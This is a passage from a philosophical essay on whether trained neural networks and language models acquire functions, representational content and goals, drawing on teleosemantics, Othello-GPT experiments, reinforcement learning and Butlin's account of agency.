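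Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, answers the objection about directed change by comparing training to selective breeding, where people also bias the outcome. The comparison isn't quite right, because gradient descent determines the changes themselves, while breeders choose which animals reproduce but usually have to wait for useful mutations.

### Selection in a single network

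Many biologists and philosophers, including Sober, hold that natural selection requires a population. Arthur argues that cumulative selection, a broader process, does not. It requires only that a system's state varies, that some states last longer than others, and that each state is much like the ones just before it. Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of letters. Someone who spun every wheel once a second could expect to wait about $10^{25}$ years for a particular phrase. If each wheel stopped as soon as it showed the right letter, the wait would be about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it has no offspring.

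Arthur counts gradient descent as cumulative selection because weights that predict badly soon change a lot, while weights that predict well hardly change. This shows that building something complex and improbable doesn't require a population, but not that the result has functions, since a marble jostled in a bowl also seems to meet the three conditions.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows how close the two processes are mathematically. Suppose that longer-beaked finches leave more offspring and that chicks inherit their parents' beaks exactly. The change in the average beak length from one generation to the next is then

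$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \mathrm{Var}(\theta)\, f$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ is how much beaks vary and $f$ is how steeply relative fitness rises with beak length. In gradient descent, the change in a weight is the step size times how steeply performance rises with that weight. The step size does the job of the variance. A population of identical finches can't respond to selection, and a network with a step size of zero can't learn. Frank treats the population and the single network as two interpretations of the same equation, and describes the equation itself as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. The finches' variance, however, consists of actual birds, some of which did worse than others. Nothing in a single network corresponds to the losing finches.

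This matters on Garson's theory, which gives functions only to members of a population that affect one another's chances of lasting. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) finds something like a population inside the network. It treats the random starting weights as the initial variation, from which gradient descent amplifies useful patterns and weakens others. This resembles the developing brain, with its surplus of connections. But this account leaves out that training creates values that weren't there at the start. The signal weight ended at 1.0, though neither weight began near that. Arthur distinguishes cumulative selection from a sieve, which only filters the beads poured into it, and training does more than filter in this way.

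Parts of a network do seem to compete. Suppose that both inputs of the small network always equal the answer. If both weights start at 0, the first example raises each to 0.5, and the predictions are right from then on. If one weight instead starts at 0.8, the first error is only 0.2, and the other weight rises no higher than 0.1. Any error that one weight corrects leaves less for the other to correct. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a larger case, from work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, in which a model learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The model first memorised its training examples, but a general method that treats numbers as positions on a circle later displaced the memorisation.

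So Garson's condition may hold within a single network, but more plausibly for patterns of weights than for individual weights. This is because a pattern that implements one way of doing something can disappear, while a weight that shrinks to zero is still part of the network.

### Weights, circuits and models

Every update changes nearly all of a network's weights at once, which makes it unclear what training selects. Gradient descent adjusts each weight individually, which is more precise than natural selection, where an animal with a good heart and bad eyes survives or dies as a whole. But each weight's adjustment depends on all the other weights. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and that the output should equal the input. The network works perfectly if both weights are 1 or both are −1, so whether −1 is a good value for $a$ depends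 on $b$. We can't describe either weight's job without mentioning the other weight, but the pair has a job, which is to pass on the input unchanged.

Circuits, meaning groups of weights that carry out some step together, are therefore better candidates for having functions than single weights. Similarly, a gene's effect depends on other genes, but a heart has a function we can state fairly simply. It is often hard to say where a circuit begins and ends, and a weight may belong to several circuits. That makes some functions vague, but it doesn't show that there are none.

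Companies also select whole models when they train several versions and keep the one that does best in tests. People make this choice, for reasons that may have little to do with the training loss. Such selection could give the whole model a function like a tool's, alongside any functions that training gave its circuits.

### By-products of training

A heart's thumping doesn't help it pump blood, and trained networks probably also have features that contribute nothing. Suppose the small network had a third input, which was 0 in every training example. Each update multiplies the error by the input, so the third weight would stay at its starting value of 0.2 however long training lasted. If the input later became 1, the weight would shift the prediction by 0.2, but nothing in the weight's history would make this effect its function.

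A more common problem is that a network may contain information it doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But the activations might only have preserved the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and worked out the board itself. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations so that, according to the probe, a square had changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which is strong evidence that the model was using information about the board.

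This experiment shows that the states have a role function. It is easy to infer that they also have a selected function, because training scored the model on predicting moves, and information about the board greatly improves those predictions. A large language model learns to do thousands of things, so it is much harder to tell which of them a given circuit helped with, or when.

A correlation between an activation and some property of the world is also not good evidence by itself. Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible chance correlations of this kind grows with model size. Researchers who look for a pattern that tracks, say, the time of day are therefore more likely to find one in a larger model, whether or not training contributed to it.

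Sometimes it is hard to tell whether something is a by-product. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Shai and colleagues in which models encoded information about what might come several tokens later, and they take this to show richer internal models than the training objective strictly required. If the objective didn't require this information, training may not have selected for it, and it would then have no function. But training scores a model's prediction of every token in a text, so information about later tokens may well have lowered the loss when the model had to predict them.

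### Whether functions need an organism

Some philosophers would deny that any of this amounts to function, because nothing is good or bad for a network. Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard, for example, tie functions to what helps a system maintain the conditions for its own existence. A heart's pumping does this by keeping the animal alive, but a low loss doesn't help a network continue to exist, since a bad model can be stored as safely as a good one.

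Selected-effects theories don't require a function to benefit the individual that has it. Males of some small Australian marsupials put so much effort into a single mating season that they greatly increase their risk of dying, yet this behaviour has the function of producing offspring. One could reply that reproduction is itself part of an organism's good. But Shea's lever-pressing rat gains neither survival nor offspring, and its behaviour still has a function under theories that count learning directly. Under these theories, it doesn't matter whether the learner is an organism.

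Even if a definition has room for machines, we need a reason to include them, and Butlin offers two. The first is that learning from feedback builds up complex adaptations step by step in machines, as it does in animals, and allows a system to reach the same outcome in different circumstances. This is a good reason, because it appeals to the features that made functions useful for explaining animals. The second is that every actual learning process comes from natural selection or from intelligent designers, and so has a function itself, which should make us more confident that its products have functions too. That is true, but it may support the opposing view, because a function that a circuit inherits from gradient descent may come ultimately from the engineers' purposes. To have a function independent of those purposes, the circuit needs one that comes directly from feedback.

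The objection is more convincing about interests than about functions. A network can have functions without having a welfare, and nothing in its training shows that a high loss is bad for it. But a theory of content requires only that functions distinguish success from failure, and a history of feedback can establish that distinction without making failure bad for anyone.

### Copied weights

A company may run thousands of copies of a trained model, none of which has itself been trained. Butlin uses "system" to mean a particular implementation, and counts a system's output as an action only if that system has undergone the right kind of learning. Taken strictly, this would mean that a model's outputs stop counting as actions when someone moves its weights to another computer. It seems better to treat the original's training as part of the copy's history, because it explains the copy's weights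 just as well as the original's. Butlin already accepts that a model's outputs still count as actions after engineers permanently stop its training, so a system doesn't need to be able to continue learning.

On theories that say direct functions require ancestors, the circuits in a copied model have a stronger claim to direct functions than those in the original, because nothing in a newly trained network need be a copy of anything. If engineers copy a model because it performs well, the circuits in the copies do have ancestors, and what those ancestors did helps explain why the copies exist. But copying a file reproduces every by-product as faithfully as every useful circuit, so being a copy isn't enough for a function. The copied circuit must also have contributed to whatever made the model worth copying.

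Engineers can in principle produce two networks with identical weights without copying, by repeating a training run with the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order. The second network's circuits have functions because of their own training.

If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, the result would be the machine equivalent of Swampman. Butlin, like Millikan and Shea, thinks that such a creature lacks the relevant status at first. Landau and Keren use Swampman to ask whether language models can represent anything without an evolutionary past. Following Shea, they answer that learning, design and stabilisation can take evolution's place. Unlike Swampman, ordinary language models have been through a long period of learning. Design, however, could give them only derived content.

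A chance network could acquire functions through training even if training never changed it. Suppose the small network happened to start with a signal weight of 1 and a noise weight of 0. Every prediction would be right, so every error would be zero and training would leave both weights unchanged. The weights would still have lasted because of what they did, since training would have changed them if the network's predictions had been wrong. On Butlin's scheme, which counts features that feedback preserves as well as those it modifies, the signal weight would gradually acquire a function. An identical network that nobody trained or tested would make the same predictions but have no functions.

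Millikan's point that complex organisation is good evidence of a history also applies to large networks. Guessing a particular sequence of 23 letters at random would take far longer than the age of the universe, and a large model has billions of weights.

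## What a trained state is about: words, the world or the designers' purpose

Even if training gives some of a language model's circuits functions, and the states they produce have content as a result, it may be hard to say what that content is. Pre-training scores a model only on predicting text. A state that becomes active whenever a passage concerns the capital of Poland might be about the city of Warsaw, or only about the word "Warsaw" and the words that tend to appear near it.

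In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar question about older AI programs. His symbol grounding problem is how symbols could connect with anything except other symbols. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese could look up any string of characters, but would find only more characters. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a version for language models in 2020. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Its messages about coconuts may look sensible, but most people feel that the octopus doesn't mean anything by them.

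As with the Chinese room, this intuition is mainly about understanding. If function explains content, we also need to know why the octopus's brain kept some internal states and not others, and the story leaves this out.

### Proximate and ultimate functions

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that a language model's states can be about the world even if the model has only processed text. It sets two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. The paper doesn't claim that such a model understands anything; cells in the visual cortex, after all, represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

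They think the condition about information is easy to meet. People wrote the text, and what they wrote depended on what the world was like. The link is indirect, but so are many of ours. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A large collection of text can carry a lot of information about what coconuts are like, even though the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby, since people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary.

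The condition about function is harder to meet, and Coelho Mollo and Millière address it by distinguishing two kinds of function. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and success at this depends only on the text. Its ultimate functions are the broader things it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately, and success at these can depend on how the world is.

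Their main argument is that training on human feedback supplies ultimate functions of this kind. Raters are often told to prefer honest or factually accurate answers. An answer about Poland's capital then gets a higher reward partly because it is true, so training tends to preserve internal states that carry the right information about Poland. Those states acquire the function of carrying that information, and when one of them leads the model to name the wrong city, that state misrepresents the facts. The states can have this function even if the model is unreliable, just as mating displays can have the function of attracting mates even if most displays fail.

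Coelho Mollo and Millière describe ultimate functions as goals that the model "is tasked with achieving". This wording is risky, since a state's content would be derived if the state had its function only because somebody set the model a task. Their argument is stronger if the function comes from the feedback itself, regardless of what anyone meant the model to do.

On this account, giving a model visual input or a robot body doesn't automatically make its states about the world. A model that receives images may still represent only patterns of pixels, if nothing in its training depended on what the images showed. SayCan used a language model to break instructions into steps, while separate software moved a robot. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so they didn't change what its states were about. RT-2, by contrast, learned through further training to turn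 images and instructions into a robot's movements. Some of its states plausibly survived that training because they carried information about the objects the robot had to handle.

### If Poland moved its capital

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, also uses a model's training history to decide what counts as success for it. In the paper's example, Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first. Most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw, and so does a language model that has had no further training. The model's answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to produce the most probable continuation, because people's writing habits haven't changed.

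Williams argues that a model's task depends on what stabilised its behaviour. Pre-training favours probable continuations. True continuations are often probable, but pre-training would reinforce the most probable one even if it were false. In training on human feedback, raters mark down some answers for being false or incoherent, so this training selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. A model trained this way can have the task of answering truthfully, in which case its "Warsaw" would be a mistake.

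This is a real difference, but it may be less sharp than Williams suggests. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. The reward usually comes from a second network trained to predict their preferences, so there are several steps between the facts and any change in the weights. If raters share a false belief, feedback won't correct it either. Williams could reply that the truth of an answer normally helps to explain why raters like it. But the truth also helps to explain what people write, since most people who call Warsaw the capital do so because it is. Both pre-training and feedback pass on people's errors, though raters have at least been told to look for errors. This seems to be the same problem as in the frog case, where several links in a causal chain all helped to explain why a mechanism spread.

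The argument is stronger when the reward depends directly on the outcome rather than on anyone's opinion of it. For example, when a model writes a program and an automatic check runs it, the reward depends on what the program does. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of newer robot models, whose training combines images, language and records of movement. Training preserves some of these models' states because they help the system choose actions that have the right physical result.

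### What prediction alone can select

A model with only pre-training could still have states that are about the world, not only about text. Selection favoured frogs for leaving offspring, but it doesn't follow that everything in a frog's brain is about offspring. Frogs managed to reproduce partly by tracking flies, and a model could similarly predict text partly by tracking facts about the world.

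Williams allows for this. Suppose a passage appears to be by someone who is bad at geography. A model might predict the next word by starting from the correct capital and then adjusting for the writer's ignorance. It would then have an internal state about the capital, even though its overall task was only prediction. But the model might instead rely directly on patterns among words, with no step that concerns the capital. We can't tell which it does just by knowing the task of the whole system.

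Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason to expect trained states to track the world to some extent. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, and a model has a limited number of weights. Storing a fact once and using it to predict thousands of differently worded sentences takes fewer weights than storing all the sentences. Training should therefore favour states that track the situations the text describes. This makes such states likely, but it doesn't identify any particular one. A compact summary of how people use words could also save weights.

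Othello-GPT, the small model trained on lists of Othello moves, became the standard test case in 2023. The original experiments had shown that the model used information about the board, and Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a simpler description of the states involved. The model recorded squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Each of these labels corresponded to a direction in the space of possible activations. When the researchers pushed the activations along such a direction to turn one of the opponent's pieces into the player's own, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

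Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that these states have the function of carrying information about the board, because carrying it helped the model predict legal moves. The finding by Nanda and colleagues fits this view well, since which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is. However, the position of the pieces follows entirely from the list of moves, and a program can generate such lists by choosing legal moves at random, with no board anywhere. We could therefore describe the same states as tracking a complicated property of the list, and the experiments give no reason to prefer either description.

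Imperfect records of Othello games might show whether a model's state is about the board or the list of moves. Suppose the clerks recording the games sometimes wrote down a move wrongly. The players' later moves would depend on the real board, so a model that could work out the real position would predict them better than one that relied on the list. If training preserved a state because it helped the model do this, the board rather than the list would explain the state's success. Ordinary text contains many errors, omissions and lies, so pre-training on it may sometimes reward tracking the facts. But Othello also has a fixed board and exact rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pre-training gives states content about the world in limited domains.

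Experiments on models trained on ordinary text are less conclusive. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how language models complete questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the network added a vector to its activations that changed its developing answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it often moved "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. So the model probably uses the relation between a country's vector and its capital's vector. But "Beijing" is both the likely word and the name of the right city, so the result doesn't show whether the vector is about the word or the city.

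Yida Chen and colleagues came closer to testing this. They used probes to find directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Williams points out that neither model had been trained on human feedback, so by the standard of its own training each should have been judged on whether its answers were probable, not whether they were true. Chen's team also didn't test whether patterns among words would explain the results as well as real geography does.

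Williams proposes an experiment to compare the two. Text may link Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could change a model's activations to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match the patterns among words more closely. Whichever change improved the model's predictions more would show what the states were tracking. This looks like a good test, and in principle its results could differ between parts of the same model.

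Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either stage of training gives a model's states content about the world. A model could learn to predict sentences in a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing, so successful prediction doesn't require contact with the world. That is right, but a model trained on such a language would have no facts to track, so the example doesn't show that a model fails to track facts when there are some.

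Grindrod finds it odd that feedback, such a marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has content, when pre-training is responsible for most of what makes these models impressive. But on Shea's account, content can begin with a short history of feedback, and a state's function doesn't depend on how much the relevant training improved the system overall. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their blog post that later stages of training have become increasingly central to what models can do.

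Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to applying teleosemantics to these trained systems at all. The argument is that the theory earned its credibility with animals that have no language, which selection shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory power when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. This is a reasonable worry about pre-training, where the only criterion is producing likely text. It is less convincing when the reward depends on whether a program runs or a robot picks up a cup. Cojocariu also holds that grounding is an achievement of organisms, which encounter the world in experience and have concerns of their own. Anyone who accepts that will consider a history of rewards irrelevant, as Searle would.

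Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of this emphasis on history. Suppose that one model goes through pre-training and feedback, while another goes only through pre-training but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights. The two would respond identically to everything, yet only the first would have the content that feedback supplies. The case resembles Swampman, except that both models have a history. It matters little in practice, because the coincidence will never happen, but it means that we can't determine what a model's states are about from its weights alone.

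### The words a model produces

Grindrod thinks we should ask about a model's words before its internal states. An ant might happen to trace the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand, but it would not have used the sentence. Theories of language explain the difference between the ant and an ordinary speaker, and some of them don't require the speaker to have any particular state of mind.

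On Millikan's theory, words and grammatical forms have functions because people keep copying them for their usefulness to speakers and hearers. A statement, for example, has the function of producing a true belief in the hearer. It does this by corresponding to a state of affairs in a regular way, somewhat as a bee's dance corresponds to the position of nectar, and this correspondence gives it a truth condition. A particular statement has this function even if the hearer doesn't believe it.

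Grindrod argues that a language model's sentences belong to the same lineage. The ant's marks have the shape of English words by coincidence, whereas a model produces words because of how people have used them. A large model has become sensitive to many of the reasons people use a word where they do. A very simple program that chooses each word only from the word before it might also seem to produce words because of how people have used them, but it picks up very little about those reasons. So a word's function helps explain why the large model produced it, and on this view the word is meaningful.

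Grindrod draws a similar conclusion from the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished producers, who deal directly with the thing a name refers to and can add information about it, from consumers, who only pass the information on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". A language model would be a consumer of every name it uses and depend on people for all of them.

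These arguments make it plausible that a model's sentences are true or false, unless meaning requires the speaker to have intentions. But they don't show that the model has any content of its own. If people had kept the word "Warsaw" in use for some other purpose, the model's "Warsaw" would have meant something else. A photocopier also produces sentences that are meaningful because of how people have used the words, yet nothing inside it is about Warsaw. Unlike a photocopier, a language model composes new sentences, and something inside it must explain how. Millikan's theory of words leaves open whether that explanation involves states about cities or only states about words.

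### Functions from people's purposes

If a model is a tool, perhaps its makers' purposes settle what it is about. Wheeler argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that ChatGPT's sentences have truth-values because its designers meant it to answer questions with true sentences. A thermostat intends nothing, but when it displays "70.3 F" it displays a truth, because people designed it to do so. No one needs to have the particular sentence in mind. Wheeler and a son, both called Samuel, share an email account and receive automatic messages from a bank addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to only one of them, even though nobody at the bank was thinking of either.

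Wheeler rejects the view that a model inherits what its words refer to from the people who wrote its training text, on the grounds that training uses the text only as data about sequences of words, much as someone could count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what the books say. The comparison is weak because predicting how an argument continues, unlike counting "and"s, often depends on what the argument says. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of itself, which are a poor guide to its internal workings. The argument from design doesn't depend on the comparison or on those descriptions, and it seems right about the thermostat and the bank. But designers also want chatbots to write stories and jokes, so their purposes can't make truth the standard for every sentence.

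It is harder to see how the designers' purposes could apply to the internal states. Nobody at an AI company decided what a given circuit should do, and Clint Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of such opaque networks therefore don't have functions that come from intentions. Such functions would require the engineers to have beliefs about how the components work, which the engineers lack. If Hurshman is right, any functions these components have, beyond mere roles, must come from training.

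*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that people's purposes can give a system's components functions after all. First, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the deployment function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. Second, if a component contributes to the whole system's function by doing a certain thing, then doing that thing is the component's deployment function, even if nobody knows about the component.

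Roman concrete is the paper's main example. The Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs does because it contains minerals that form tiny plates which resist cracking. The Romans could not have known this, but the paper holds that the minerals had the function of forming these plates, because that is how they helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. Similarly, a circuit could have the function of carrying information about capitals if that is how it helps a chatbot answer questions correctly.

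This answers Hurshman well, since it seems natural to say what a part of a tool is for even when its maker never knew about the part. But a damaged circuit no longer contributes anything, so on a strict reading it would lose its function, as on Cummins's theory, instead of malfunctioning. The paper refers to a component's "characteristic" contribution, which suggests comparing what the circuit does now with what it normally does. That comparison is easier for software than for hearts, because engineers can check the damaged copy against thousands of identical undamaged ones.

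*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* concludes that deployment functions are better than historical ones for interpreting AI systems. Both kinds of function allow for malfunction and error. But researchers who look inside a model usually want to know how it performs the tasks people now use it for, and why it sometimes fails at them. What training favoured may be irrelevant to these questions.

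### The wrong capital of Australia

The two approaches can give different accounts of what a single state is about. Suppose a company answers geography questions with a model that has only been pre-trained, and one of the model's circuits survived pre-training because it predicted which city a writer would name as a country's capital. For most countries, writers named the real capital. Careful writers also did so for Australia, but careless ones often named Sydney, and the circuit learned to predict that too, using bad spelling as a clue.

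A customer now types a badly spelled question about the capital of Australia. The circuit goes into a state that favours "Sydney", and the model gives that answer.

If training determines the state's function, that function is to carry information about what this sort of writer would say, and the state is accurate because such a writer would say "Sydney". But the company uses the model to give correct answers, and the circuit normally contributes by supplying the real capital. If this use determines the function, the state is mistaken, because its function is to carry information about the capital, which is Canberra.

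The company has good reason to call the answer an error, but the training history explains the error better. From that history, an engineer could predict that the model will go wrong when questions are badly spelled and do better when they are well written, which is what the engineer would need to know to fix it. This weakens the claim that researchers who want to predict failures can ignore history. If the company then trained the model on feedback from people who knew the right answers, the circuit might change, or gradually acquire the new function of tracking the real capital, and the two approaches would agree.

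The content that training gives this state also doesn't fit neatly under either "words" or "the world". What careless writers believe about Australia is a fact about the world, but not about Australia's government. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' states may have contents that don't match human concepts, because what counted as success in training was so different from anything in our past. We can at least put "the city that someone who writes like this would name" into words, but other contents might be much harder to translate.

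### Whether the content is borrowed

A novelist might use another copy of the same model to write dialogue for a character who is bad at geography. When the character has to name the capital of Australia, the model supplies "Sydney". If deployment determines content, the state is now accurate, because the circuit is helping to produce believable dialogue. Yet the circuit is identical to the one that made a mistake for the company. On this view, its content has changed because the novelist wanted something different from it, just as the state of Dennett's two-bitser changed its meaning in Panama.

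Content fixed by deployment is therefore derived content. Although nobody knew about the circuit, what users want from the whole system still determines what the circuit counts as being about. Likewise, if the Romans had wanted concrete that would crumble in the sea, the same minerals would have been a defect. Neither deployment functions nor Wheeler's argument from design can therefore show that a model has content of its own. Researchers can still use deployment functions as a tool, since they may not care whether a model's content is original.

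Critics say that content from training is just as dependent on people. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, asks how a trained model differs from an ordinary controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature. Engineers adjust the controller until it works well, so its settings also survive because they guide successful behaviour, and in both cases a person judges the success. If the engineers calculate the settings in advance, the controller differs from a trained model because feedback plays no part and its functions come from its design. If they find the settings by trial and error, a theory that relies on feedback may imply that the controller has some very simple content, which is awkward, but no more awkward than attributing such content to bacteria.

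Human judgement of the results doesn't by itself make the content derived. Breeders judged pointer dogs too, but what a pointer's brain states are about doesn't depend on what breeders now want. Likewise, if a rater later changed their mind, that wouldn't alter which answers earned rewards during training, or why.

A more worrying problem is that raters reward the answer "Warsaw" only because they read it as the name of a city. Their interpretation is then part of the history that is supposed to give the model's states content without an interpreter. But someone who teaches a dog to fetch slippers also rewards it because of what they mean by "slippers", and the dog's state on spotting the slippers is still about them, since it had to find them to get the reward. The comparison is imperfect because the dog can see and smell the slippers, while the model has only text about Warsaw and raters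 who may be wrong about it. A model that learns to write programs by having them run is more like the dog, because its reward depends on what the program does and nobody has to read the program first.

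## From having a function to having a goal

A heart has a function but no goal. A goal is an outcome by which we can judge a whole system's behaviour a success or a failure, and which helps to explain that behaviour. Shea's squirrel has the goal of getting the nuts, which explains why it tries the thin branch, and if it ends up on the ground, it has failed. We can also judge whether a heart's pumping succeeds, but a heart doesn't do one thing in order to be able to do another. An agent, in the minimal sense, is a system that pursues goals, whether or not it plans or reflects on its motives. A network could therefore have circuits with functions, and states that are about things, without being any more of an agent than a heart is.

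### Dretske's account of action

Dretske held that behaviour is action when thought controls it, and he explained thought in terms of learning. Butlin illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets.

1. The bird's visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view.
2. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds them tasty. Each success strengthens the connection between the visual state and pecking.
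3. The connection forms partly because the state correlates with red pellets. If it had correlated with gravel, pecking in that state would not have paid.

The bird has now learned to use the state as an indicator of red pellets. Dretske concludes that the state represents them, and that the bird pecks because it "thinks" they are there. He cares that the content helps to explain the behaviour. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would break whatever her words meant. The bird's case is different because the correlation that gives the state its content also explains why the state causes pecking.

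A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a wild flower that changes colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that correlates with the season. Dretske holds that neither acts, because neither learned the connection between its internal state and its behaviour. An engineer set up that connection in the thermostat, and natural selection set it up in the plant.

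In 1991 Dennett asked why learning should be necessary if evolution or design can produce the same arrangement. Replying that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents only restates the verdict he was questioning. Butlin suggests adding that an agent should be partly independent of the information that went into its original form, and otherwise grants the learning requirement for the sake of argument. This suggestion fits the thermostat, whose responses all reflect what its designer knew. It fits the newly hatched cuckoo less well, because the cuckoo has had no chance to learn to roll other eggs out of the nest, yet it seems to be doing something and not merely undergoing a change, as a flower does.

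The learning requirement led Dretske (1993) to argue, in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, that it can't, because genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning and being artificial excludes this. But Butlin points out that Dretske's 1988 book had discussed learning in neural networks. If a machine can learn, the argument shows at most that engineers can't install intelligence ready-made, which fits what Dretske told Dennett about artefacts that could acquire original intentionality.

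Even ready-made intelligence may be partly possible. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, distinguishes acquiring an internal state from that state coming to represent something. Engineers might build states into a machine that are "destined" to represent particular things and that start to do so once the machine is at work. On this view, a machine may need to get only a little from experience.

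### AlexNet and the Atari player

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because AlexNet meets them but doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its panda pattern came to produce the answer "panda" because the pattern correlated with pictures of pandas.

AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own behaviour. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* gives the example of a young plover that learns to survive by hopping around in its surroundings.

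Butlin's main example of reinforcement learning is DQN, a network that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained to play Atari video games. It reached human-level performance in 2015. Its inputs are the pixels on the screen, its outputs are joystick moves and button presses, and its reward is the change in the score. Nobody labels the correct move. DQN's moves also change what appears on the screen next, so a move that brings no reward may be the only way to reach a position where high scores are possible.

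On Butlin's instrumental view, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It responds to different inputs with different outputs, at least partly because it has learned to.
- The process that shaped these responses is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

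DQN meets both conditions, while AlexNet fails the second. In Butlin's five-part scheme, any feedback that stabilises a feature can give it a function, but a goal requires feedback that includes the next input as well as a reward. DQN's goal belongs to the whole system, because only the whole system plays the game.

### How credit passes back

DQN uses a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. After each action it calculates the temporal-difference error:

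$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

$R$ is the reward the system has just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $a'$ is the action that looks best there. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The error is the difference between the new and old estimates of how good the action just taken was. The system then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one, and the learning rate determines how far.

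Suppose a game starts in a room with a coin and a door. Taking the coin earns 2 points and ends the game. Opening the door earns nothing but leads to a room with a chest. Opening the chest earns 10 points and ends the game. The learning rate is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and every estimate starts at 0. While exploring, the system happens to go through the door and open the chest in four consecutive games.

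| Game | Error for the door | New estimate for the door | Error for the chest | New estimate for the chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.375 | 6.19 | 1.25 | 9.38 |

In the first game, opening the door earns nothing and leads to a room where no action yet has an estimate above 0, so the door's estimate stays at 0. Opening the chest then earns 10, and the chest's estimate rises halfway, to 5. In the second game, the door still earns nothing, but it now leads to a chest with an estimate of 5. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, and the door's estimate rises by half the error, to 2.25.

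That is already more than the coin can ever be worth. From then on, a system that chooses the action with the highest estimate will open the door, although opening it has never earned a point. With more practice, the estimates approach 9 for the door and 10 for the chest. If $\gamma$ were 0, the estimate for the door would stay at 0 and the system would take the coin.

We can now explain an action by what it makes possible later, which we couldn't do for AlexNet. DQN uses a neural network instead of a table, so it can make estimates for screens it has never seen.

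The program R-Max learns what follows each action and looks several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each action, without recording where the action led. Butlin counts systems that use either method as agents. A robot programmed to run one particular maze doesn't count, because it hasn't learned its movements, even though they are instrumental. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally isn't an agent either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

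Monte Carlo control makes it harder to justify excluding natural selection. A cuckoo hatchling gains nothing at the moment it ejects an egg, but later it gets all the food. Selection favoured the behaviour because of that later benefit, and it depended on the results of whole lives, somewhat as Monte Carlo control depends on the results of whole games. So only the learning requirement excludes the hatchling, and instrumental value gives that requirement no extra support. Butlin accepts that the account still needs testing on biological cases.

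### Mimics and frozen systems

Engineers could record every choice made by the system that learned to open the door, then train a second network on the recordings by supervised learning. In each example, the input is the first room and the correct answer is "open the door". The second network would behave just like the first. Butlin denies that this mimic is an agent, because its own learning was not sensitive to what opening the door led to. The 10 points in the chest explain the mimic's behaviour only through their effect on the system that supplied the examples.

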